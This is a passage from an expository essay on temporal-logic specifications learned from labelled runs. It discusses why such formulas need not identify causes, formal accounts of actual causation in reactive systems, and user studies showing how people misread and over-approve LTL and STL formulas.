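Natural variation sometimes exposes the mistake. If the floor were dry in ten of the runs with the faulty mode, the robot would still spill in those runs without driving fast on wet floor, so A would misclassify them. A method that tolerates errors of up to 10 per cent could still return A and treat these ten runs, the most informative ones, as noise.

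### Early symptoms and selected runs

A pattern can also come before the recorded outcome because it is a symptom of trouble that has already begun. Suppose the robot slows down wherever its map shows a freshly mopped floor. In the bad runs, the cup is cracked and drips water onto the dry corridor. The moisture sensor registers a wet floor, but the robot keeps going at full speed because its map shows nothing unusual. At the end of the run, someone finds the cup empty and labels the run bad.

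Formula A separates these runs too, because the robot drives fast on wet floor only when the cup is leaking. The leak caused the wet floor, so driving slower or mopping would not repair the cup. The log still seems to show a cause followed by its effect, because the pattern appears well before anyone notices the empty cup.

The way someone assembled the sample can also create a pattern that has no causal role. Suppose the robot made 500 runs in a hotel lobby, where it always drove fast on wet floor, and 500 in a dry laboratory. It spilled in 50 runs in each place, so the spill rate was 10 per cent regardless of the floor. An engineer then collects bad runs from guests' complaints and good runs from the laboratory's archive:

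| | Fast on wet floor, spill | Fast on wet floor, no spill | Otherwise, spill | Otherwise, no spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| Engineer's sample | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A classifies every run in the sample correctly but gets half of all 1,000 runs wrong. This kind of error is easier to discover than the one in the faulty-mode case, because testing A on unselected runs will reveal it. With the faulty mode, A will keep classifying new runs correctly as long as nobody interferes with the robot.

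### One thing after another

People can easily mistake temporal formulas for causal statements because they often read "whenever p, then later q" as "p brings about q". The formula G(request → F grant) only requires that every request has a grant at the same step or later. *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) compares two arbiters, components that divide access to a resource between two clients. One grants each client access in turn, whether or not anyone has asked, and the other grants access only on request.

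In a recorded run of the arbiter that takes turns, each client happens to request access just when its turn comes, so every request gets a grant. If we remove client 1's requests and leave client 0's unchanged, client 1 still gets its grants. If we do the same to a run of the other arbiter, client 1's grants disappear. Both recorded runs satisfy the formula, but client 1's requests caused its grants only in the second.

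The strengthening test for vacuity doesn't detect this difference. Client 1 gets infinitely many grants in both runs, so the test result is the same for both arbiters, namely that the request plays no role in satisfying the rule. To tell whether a request helps produce the grant, one has to know what the arbiter would have done without it.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition of actual causation, the relation between a particular event and what it brought about. They describe a situation with variables and equations, like the ones for the robot. In *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's later book, Rosenberg and Glymour summarize the basic idea as follows. One event causes another if the second would have been different had the first been different, provided some things stayed the same.

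Halpern's revised version, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), has three conditions:

- The cause and the effect both happened.
- There is a way to change the cause so that the effect doesn't happen, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the cause meets the other two conditions.

The example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle shows why holding something fixed can matter. Suzy's rock always arrives first, so Billy's hits the bottle only if she doesn't throw.

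| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and "Billy hits" stays at "no" | no | yes | no | no | no |

The last row makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle without it, even if other variables are held at their actual values.

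The definition gives the right answer for the robot with the faulty mode. If we set "fast on wet floor" to 0, the grip stays loose and the cup still spills, whatever else we hold fixed, so the fast driving is not a cause of the spill. The loose grip and the faulty mode are causes. For the robot whose speed shakes the cup, the fast driving is a cause. The labelled runs are the same for both robots, so the difference in causes comes entirely from the equations.

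IBM's red dots on hardware traces rely on an earlier form of this definition, but they explain the formula's verdict. Driving fast on wet floor causes a run to violate A, even when the robot's grip causes the spill. An engineer who sees a dot on f at step 1 learns why the run violated A, but may wrongly conclude that the cup spilled for the same reason.

### Causes in systems that keep running

Halpern and Pearl's definition mainly suits situations with a limited number of variables. A controller that never stops has a new set of variables at every step, and Coenen and colleagues note that a direct application can return infinitely many events as causes. They therefore let the cause be a temporal property of the system's inputs, such as "client 1 eventually makes a request", and the effect a temporal property of its outputs. Given a recorded run and a proposed cause, they check three things:

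1. The run has both the cause property and the effect property.
2. For each of the closest input sequences that lack the cause property, the effect disappears when the system runs on that sequence. As with Billy's rock, the check may reset parts of the altered run to what actually happened.
3. No stricter property of the inputs passes the same checks.

The second check requires a model of the system that determines which outputs can follow any sequence of inputs. A collection of labelled runs isn't enough unless it happens to include the altered runs and specifies which variables are inputs. The good run [f][f][ ][ ] and the bad run [f][f,w][ ][ ] differ only in w at step 1. This would show that the water made the difference if the floor were an input that nothing else influenced and if nothing else had changed between the two runs, but we can't tell from the log whether either condition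 holds.

Coenen and colleagues also prove that no property of single runs can express this kind of causation. Their argument compares two systems, which we can picture as beeping machines. The first starts beeping at step 1 and never stops. The second does the same unless someone presses a mute button at step 0. On a run of the second machine where nobody presses the button, the failure to press it is a cause of the beeping. In the first machine, nothing could have prevented the beeping.

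Suppose a formula were true of all of a machine's runs exactly when not pressing the button causes the beeping. It would be true of every run of the machine with the button. The other machine's only run is one of these, so the formula would also be true of all that machine's runs, even though not pressing the button doesn't cause the beeping there. More data or a larger formula would not remove this limit. Establishing causation requires comparing runs with each other, which Coenen and colleagues do with a logic that can refer to several runs at once. They prove that a computer can always decide whether causation holds, given a finite-state system and a recorded run that ends in a repeating loop.

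### Adding "would have" to the logic

*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) adds an operator to temporal logic for "if p had been the case, q would have been the case". The operator is based on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that such a statement is about the closest possible situations in which p is true.

Finkbeiner and Siber give the example of an elevator that shuttles between the bottom and middle floors of a three-storey building. It never moves up twice in a row, so its run vacuously satisfies both "if it ever moves up twice in a row, it reaches the top" and "if it ever moves up twice in a row, it never reaches the top". With the counterfactual operator, only "if it had moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top" is true. Checking this requires a description of how the elevator moves, which they supply as another formula.

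There may be no closest altered run. Suppose the proposed cause is that a client makes requests infinitely often. Any altered run without this property has a last request, and a run whose last request comes later is closer to the original, so no run is closest. Coenen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a suitable measure of distance. Finkbeiner and Siber argue that restricting the measure in this way makes the inferred causes less precise, and they define operators that work even when no closest run exists.

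Someone must propose a cause before it can be checked. An early program searched through candidates, but it was guaranteed to succeed only for effects whose sole temporal operator is X. In 2024, members of the same research group published an algorithm that computes the cause directly for a class of effects that includes every LTL formula. The result can be a temporal formula or an equivalent automaton, so it may look just like the output of a learning algorithm, but this algorithm takes a model of the system, one run and an effect as input.

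### When the delay is the cause

*Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* applies the same approach to systems in which exact timing matters. In its main example, two components must never be in their critical sections at the same time, and each has to stay there for exactly three time units after entering. The first component enters at time 1 and the second at time 2, so they overlap. The method finds four causes:

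- the first component didn't wait longer;
- the second component didn't wait longer;
- the first component entered its critical section;
- the second component entered its critical section.

The first component's entry at time 1 is a case like Suzy's throw. If the component does something else at time 1, its next action, at time 4, takes it into the critical section instead of out of it. The second component is there until time 5, so the two still overlap. If the method holds nothing fixed, it has to change two events to prevent the violation. If it lets the action at time 4 lead to the same place as in the original run, the entry at time 1 is a cause by itself.

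These altered runs have to obey the system's rules, unlike the minimal changes to a recorded run that a formula alone determines. For example, if a component enters its critical section later, it also leaves later. The method therefore needs a model of each component, including its clocks.

The paper also tests the method on Fischer's protocol, a standard benchmark in which components use timing to take turns. In runs with 20 events, the method found five causes with an average of 1.2 events each. This took about five minutes without the step that holds things fixed and 25 minutes with it, and the causes were the same. Computing these short explanations is slow even for small systems with a complete model.

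### Learning a hidden trigger by acting

An algorithm without a model of the system may still be able to act on it and observe what happens. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, study agents in environments where a hidden sequence of events permanently changes how the environment works. Their method, TCIRL, learns the sequence and a good policy for the agent at the same time.

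In the genetic therapy example, an agent moves around a grid with four gene sites and a medicine cell. At first, the patient's symptoms tend to get worse. Once the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, with any detours in between, the symptoms tend to improve by themselves. Site 3 has no effect. Medicine brings quick relief but is harmful, and a second dose too soon ends the episode. The agent sees the symptoms but not whether that change in their tendency has happened.

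TCIRL represents its hypothesis about the trigger as a small automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and determines whether the trigger has occurred. It starts by assuming that nothing is a trigger. After each episode, it checks its hypothesis against the evidence. A rise in symptoms proves that the change had not yet happened, and a recovery without medicine proves that it had. If the hypothesis conflicts with the evidence, a SAT solver finds the smallest automaton that agrees with all the episodes that have caused a conflict so far.

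Corazza and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the hypothesis eventually gives the right answer for every history that can occur before an episode ends. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- A temporal formula over the recorded events determines when the change happens, and the change is permanent.
- Designers know of one sign that can appear only before the change and another that can appear only after it.
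- For every wrong hypothesis, some possible episode contains a sign that exposes the error.
- Episodes are long enough, and the agent keeps trying every action with at least some small probability.

They trained 50 agents for each of two tasks. In one, the agent controls the traffic lights on a road, and switching them in a certain rhythm attracts so much traffic that congestion becomes permanently worse. The table shows the average final score per episode, out of 100.

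| Learner | Genetic therapy | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Standard learner that knows the trigger | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| Standard learner without this information | 32.0 | 21.2 |

All 50 therapy agents found exactly the right automaton, after revising their hypothesis 2.2 times on average. In the traffic task, the automata differed from the true one only on sequences that end the episode, where the difference has no effect. However, Corazza and colleagues also found a fixed switching cycle that scores 63.2 and requires remembering only the last four steps. They acknowledge that good traffic control may not require tracking the trigger explicitly.

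The TCIRL paper describes its use of "causal" as narrower than Pearl's, because it refers to a pattern that changes the environment's behaviour and not to a model of interventions. Still, the agent's random actions provide some of the evidence that an experiment would. If TCIRL had only the records of a doctor who always visits site 3 just before site 4, it couldn't tell whether site 3 matters. An agent that explores at random will sometimes skip site 3 and see the patient recover anyway.

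The assumption about recorded events excludes cases like the spilling robot, in which something outside the log produces both the pattern and the outcome. If an unrecorded event triggered the change, the theorem would no longer apply. TCIRL shows that an algorithm can identify a temporal cause when it can act freely and its designers know that the cause is among the things it observes. When an algorithm has only recorded runs with labels, usually neither condition holds.

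### When a formula that names no cause is enough

A defender of learned formulas could reply that engineers often don't need causes. Kong and colleagues suggest monitoring an aircraft's descent and aborting the landing if the pattern resembles those of unsafe landings. This can save lives even if the pattern is only a symptom. Likewise, the robot with the faulty mode could sound an alarm whenever it drives fast on a wet floor. The alarm would always be right, and a person could take the cup before it spills.

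This works as long as the response doesn't depend on the pattern being the cause. Taking the cup prevents the spill whatever is wrong with the robot. If the robot responds to the alarm by slowing down, the alarm stops but the cup still spills. Training the robot to satisfy A could have the same result. The alarm also has to come early enough to be useful, and the link between pattern and outcome has to stay stable. A software update that removes the fast driving but not the loose grip would make the monitor useless, even though the formula would look the same.

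A learned formula also helps an engineer decide which experiment to run. A log with hundreds of variables offers many things to change, and A narrows them to two, the robot's speed on wet floor and the floor itself. The engineer can cap the speed in runs chosen by coin toss and compare how often capped and uncapped runs have spills. If fast driving on wet floor is the only cause, no capped run will have a spill. If the faulty mode is the cause and is on in half of all runs, the chance that ten capped runs all avoid a spill is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 per cent. Ten capped runs are therefore almost certain to show which of the two is the cause, which even a million passive recordings could not do.

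The engineer must make sure the cap changes only the speed. If installing it also restarts the software, which switches off the faulty mode, the spills will stop and A will look like the correct diagnosis. With that precaution, it is fair to say that Kong and colleagues' algorithm finds "possible causes". The farmhand can use its formula to find the corner of the field, then check the fence there before repairing it.

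## Whether people can use the formulas

To find the gap in the fence, the farmhand first has to understand the formula. Designers of learning methods often take this for granted because temporal formulas are short and have an exact meaning. But understanding a formula involves several skills, and someone may have one without the others. With formula A, G¬(f∧w), a person might have to:

- read it, which means putting it into words, such as "the robot never drives fast on wet floor";
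- judge a run against it, for example by noticing that [f][f,w][ ][ ] violates it at step 1;
- foresee what it permits, for example that a robot can satisfy A by racing through a dry corridor full of visitors, or by never leaving its charger.

Validation, or checking that a specification captures what people want, requires foresight. Someone who approves A as the robot's only rule accepts every run that satisfies it, including runs nobody has thought of. A fourth skill, writing formulas, matters less here because the algorithm writes them, but an engineer needs it to correct a learned formula that is nearly right.

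### How often researchers tested their claims

In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support of their approach, but none built that research into an algorithm. None had anyone other than its own authors interpret the formulas.

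This was one search of one database, so it may have missed some tests. Similar claims still appear. For example, *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) learns STL formulas from measurements of wireless networks and describes them as specifications that operators can "validate, understand, and act upon". It also reports that checks on complexity "yielded more interpretable formulas", which treats low complexity as a measure of interpretability.

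### Misreadings among students and researchers

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew LTL.

In the first of four rounds, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for each other and answered them. From the wrong answers, the researchers drew up a list of 15 suspected misconceptions. They tested for these in 57 students from the next year's course, then in 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and finally in 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows how often people made mistakes. The first row is calculated from the number of errors the researchers could classify.

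| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one run | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Reading a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing produced the most errors in every group. These are the main misconceptions, with r, g and b for the three lights:

| Misconception | Example |
|---|---|
| "Until" makes no promise | Thinking that r U g can be true even if green never comes on |
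| "Until" means a switch | Thinking that r U g requires red to go off when green comes on |
| "Always" goes without saying | Reading r → XXX r, which concerns only step 0, as a rule about every step |
| "Eventually" goes without saying | Writing r for "red is on at some point" |
| Wrong step | Writing r ∧ b for "red is on, and then blue is on at the next step" |
| Wrong operator | Writing (G r) U ¬r for "red stays on until it goes off", although this is true only if red is off at step 0 |
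| Forgotten earlier steps | Writing F(r ∧ X G¬r) for "red is on exactly once", although red could also have been on before |

Nearly half of the errors in judging whether a run satisfies a formula (40 of 82) came from the belief that "p until q" doesn't require q to ever happen. When people wrote formulas, they most often left out "always". Experienced users also forgot about earlier steps. Two formal methods researchers did this, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

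Some of these mistakes would matter a great deal for learned formulas. For example, someone who reads an "always" into A's rival ¬X(f∧w) would take it for a general ban on driving fast on wet floor, when it forbids this only at step 1.

Correct answers can also hide a misconception. For example, (r U g) ∧ F g is equivalent to r U g, but the unnecessary second part suggests that the writer doesn't know "until" already guarantees green. The error rates may therefore understate how many people misunderstand the logic. On the other hand, the participants had no software to help them and no real system in mind, and three of the four groups came from the same course at one university.

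### Finite runs are harder to read than they look

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the work to LTLf. They tested two classes of students learning LTLf, and 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on it. They also tested beginners on ordinary LTL, first after they read a textbook and then after a lecture.

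| Group | Errors in judging one run | Errors in reading | Errors in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| LTLf students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium group | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| LTL beginners, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| LTL beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Every group found judging runs easiest and writing hardest. The groups are harder to compare because they answered different sets of questions. The symposium group did worse than the students, but only 11 of its members said they knew LTLf in particular, and some answered in a 15-minute slot at the event.

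One of the formulas was G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)), which means that whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Seven people described it in roughly these words and added that the run needs at least three steps. But no finite run with a red light satisfies the formula, because each red light requires another one two steps later. The only finite runs that satisfy it are those in which red is never on, and they satisfy it vacuously. The seven people described each part of the formula correctly but missed what the parts imply together.

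### Foreseeing everything a formula permits

Siu and colleagues tested this last skill with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. In each case, participants saw a starting position and an STL formula that constrained the blue team's movements. They had to choose one of three answers:

- the formula is valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it wins the game;
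- it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid because some plans that satisfy it lose.

The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal methods research groups. After an introduction with practice questions, each judged 30 cases. They received a small payment for every correct answer, and the best performer won a bonus.

On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give about 33 per cent. But half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent, which is better than the average participant's score.

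Participants tended to approve formulas. More often than not, they correctly judged valid formulas but also accepted formulas that allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A winning plan doesn't prove that a formula is valid, because the formula is invalid if it also allows even one losing plan.

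Readers can easily make the same mistake with a learned formula. The TLINet formula, for example, requires normal ships to stay clear of the island for only four steps, so a ship can satisfy it and later run onto the island. Readers are more likely to think of an ordinary ship on its way to port than of a ship like that.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the answers from the 2022 study in which people judged single runs. Those participants did better overall, as expected, since they knew LTL and had only two answers to choose from. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one, which involved runs that violated the formula. The tendency to approve may therefore affect the simpler task too.

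### Format, length and expertise

Each participant in the capture-the-flag experiment saw formulas as raw STL, as indented English text with every symbol translated, and as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, and several said it helped to have the symbols explained. Yet the format made no significant difference to how often they were right, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle.

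Formula complexity made no significant difference either, though there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on more complex formulas. This is only weak evidence against the many learning methods that limit formula size for readability, because the shortest specification in the experiment had 17 symbols and the longest 49, while A has five. The result suggests that shortening a long formula to a moderately long one doesn't help much, but it leaves open whether people can foresee what a very short one permits.

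People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 participants whom the researchers classed as familiar were very confident, and about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, though the difference was too small to be useful.

### Drawing runs before answering

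If people approve a formula after imagining one good run, making them explore more might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 55 participants with a similar game, in which a blue player has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten formulas, this time choosing only between "valid" and "invalid".

One group only had to answer. The other two used active learning, in which students work with the material instead of just reading it. They had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing run that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked each run and rejected those that violated the formula.

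| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant, even though drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent. The groups were small, with about 15 people each after the researchers excluded those who gave up. The first and last groups differed by five points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, according to a rough calculation from the reported spreads. Drawing runs could therefore still have a modest benefit, though the experiment rules out a dramatic one.

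Without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs violated the formula they were supposed to satisfy. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 runs.

Drawing correct runs didn't ensure a correct answer, either. When a formula was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it, but when a formula was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have done so. They understood the formula well enough to draw winning runs that obeyed it, but overlooked the losing runs that obeyed it too. Three winning runs are poor evidence that no run obeying the formula can lose, and drawing them may even have focused people's attention on the wrong part of the problem.

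One participant found a better method, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and ask whether the formula would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers or forensic accountants, might do better than formal methods experts. Nobody in the experiment was trained to look for loopholes.

The 65 per cent here is 15 points above random guessing, which gives 50 per cent with two possible answers. The 45 per cent in the earlier experiment is 12 points above guessing, which gives 33 per cent with three. The higher figure is therefore not an improvement, and the formulas also differed, with up to 97 symbols in the later experiment. The tendency to approve invalid formulas did not clearly recur, since whether a formula was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. That tendency may depend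 on the task or on how many of the possible answers reject the formula.

### Are these tests too hard?

Both experiments required people to think about every run that a formula permits, but many uses of a learned formula don't. An engineer who uses A to decide what to investigate only has to read it. Judging runs is easier still, and a computer can do it. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a particularly demanding test. Their results are evidence against the claim that people can validate a system by reading its formulas, but not against every claim that formulas are readable.

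In the games, a computer could also have done the validation, because "reach the target within 30 steps" is precise enough to check automatically. The researchers needed a precise goal so that every question had a correct answer. People are essential when nobody has written the goal down, as with "don't frighten the visitors". Predicting whether a formula guarantees that is probably harder than predicting whether it guarantees a win in a grid game, unless familiarity with the building compensates. Someone who has worked in a hospital for years may see at once what is wrong with a rule for hospital robots, but neither experiment recruited people with such knowledge.

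Training was also short. Participants learned the logic and the game and took the test in one session, but the effects of active learning often take months to appear. The studies of LTL and LTLf suggest that teaching helps with the simpler skills, since the beginners made fewer reading mistakes after their lecture even though the questions were harder. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor whose wrong answer options are based on known misconceptions. It uses a learner's choices to identify which misconceptions they hold, then gives them more questions on those. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong, most often because they assumed an "always" that wasn't there. These totals combine new and experienced users, so they don't show how much anyone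 improved.

Siu and colleagues cite earlier work on Z, another formal specification language, in which trained computer scientists sometimes reasoned about formulas with the shortcuts that people use in everyday language. Experience predicted their accuracy better than the type of training did. But even years of experience may not be enough for validation, since the confident experts in the capture-the-flag experiment were also experienced.

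A more serious limitation is that neither experiment compared formulas with anything else, since every participant saw a formula in some form. A score of 65 per cent might be impressive if the alternative is a neural network with thousands of parameters, because nobody can tell by reading the parameters whether the network will always win. Temporal formulas may well be easier to understand than a neural network, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they are easy to understand, and it would still need testing.

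### Formulas translated into English

Language models can now describe a formula in fluent English. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses them to translate written requirements into LTL and to explain each formula briefly, linking its parts to parts of the requirement. This is meant to let people check the translation without knowing temporal logic.

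English translations of formulas can be confusing. The tutor's rule-based translator turns F(n → G z) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which its designers admit is confusing. A well-written explanation might do more than the symbol-by-symbol translation used in the capture-the-flag experiment, but the experiment still gives some reason for caution about relying on English. Even when an explanation is faithful to the formula, the reader has to work out the consequences. For example, "The robot never drives fast on wet floor" is a perfect translation of A, but it doesn't mention that a robot that never leaves its charger also satisfies A.

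*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses language models for the checking as well. It prompts a model to describe a formula in plain English without guessing what the user meant, then prompts a model to compare this description with the user's original instruction, including the objects, the timing and any negations. This can catch a mistranslated instruction without taking up anyone's time. It doesn't work for formulas learned from labelled runs, because there is no original instruction. If the person who labelled the runs never put the rule into words, they have to do the comparison themselves.

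### Choosing a formula by classifying runs

Since people judge single runs more reliably than they read or write formulas, it makes sense to give them runs to judge. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside a formula, and asking people to choose among several formulas instead of approving or rejecting one. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that does something very similar:

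1. The user describes a rule in English, and a language model proposes several formulas.
2. The tool finds runs on which the formulas disagree and shows them two at a time.
3. The user accepts or rejects each run, or says "unsure".
4. Each answer counts for or against every formula. Accepting a run supports the formulas that it satisfies and counts against the others. Rejecting a run counts against the formulas that it satisfies but supports none.
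5. A formula drops out after two votes against it. The process ends when one formula with enough support remains, or none.

This uses the same principle as the learning method that asks distinguishing queries, except that people supply the answers. If their answers rule out every formula, either none of the formulas was right or the answers were inconsistent, which is useful to know before anyone relies on a formula.

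For the LTL study, the researchers recruited 50 people online who had some programming experience and knew basic logic but were not expected to know LTL. After a tutorial, the participants worked on three rules about a panel of lights: red is on in exactly one step, red stays on for a while and then goes off for good, and whenever red is on, blue is on then or later. The candidate formulas were written by people trained in LTL, in the two studies by Greenman and colleagues, rather than suggested by a language model. The lists for the three rules contained nine, seven and three formulas, each including the correct one. Participants saw the runs but not the formulas.

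| Group | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| Novices using PICK | 84 of 150 (56.0%) |
| Trained people, 2022 study | 104 of 240 (43.3%) |
| Trained people, finite-run study | 59 of 134 (44.0%) |

Novices did surprisingly well to match trained people, but the comparison favours the tool because the trained people had to write a formula from nothing, while the novices had a hidden list that always contained the right answer. Most of the novices' advantage also came from the first rule, where they did significantly better than both earlier groups. The other two rules showed no significant difference. Prasad and colleagues conclude only that, over all three rules, the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than trained people.

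Participants could not see the formulas, so the study is evidence that examples help, but not that pairing them with formulas does. The same researchers tested the pairing in two other formal languages: regular expressions, which describe text patterns, and access-control policies, which determine who may do what with a file. For each language, 50 people chose directly from a list of expressions, 50 classified examples with the list in view, and 50 classified examples without it.

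| Problem | Chose from the list | Examples, list shown | Examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The people who classified examples did better on all seven problems than those who only inspected the expressions. On five of the problems, at least one of the two example groups did significantly better. For the calendar date problem, the correct answer was that none of the listed expressions was right. None of the 13 people in the inspection group who regularly used regular expressions solved both that problem and the one about strings of a and b.

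Showing the list made no significant difference to how well people classified examples. They did somewhat better without it on 24-hour times, though this could be chance. If the same is true of temporal formulas, people given both a formula and examples probably learn mostly from the examples. They might still want the formula for other reasons, such as discussing it with a colleague, and most participants said seeing the list was or would be useful.

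PICK can only show differences between the formulas on its list. If every candidate allows the robot to race through a dry corridor full of visitors, no run will distinguish them on that point. As a remedy for STL, Hurley and colleagues suggest generating varied runs that satisfy a formula with very low robustness and showing them to a person as possible edge cases. These runs could reveal a badly placed threshold because they would lie just inside it. Finding a fault that involves something the formula doesn't mention, such as the visitors, would require a different kind of search.

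People also make mistakes when they classify runs. In early trials with regular expressions, PICK dropped a candidate after a single vote against it, and many participants ended up with no candidates. This happened much less often once the designers required two votes. Roy and Huang's learner has no such safeguard, so one wrong answer from a human teacher could permanently remove the right formula. Roy and Huang plan to study human users and wrong labels next.
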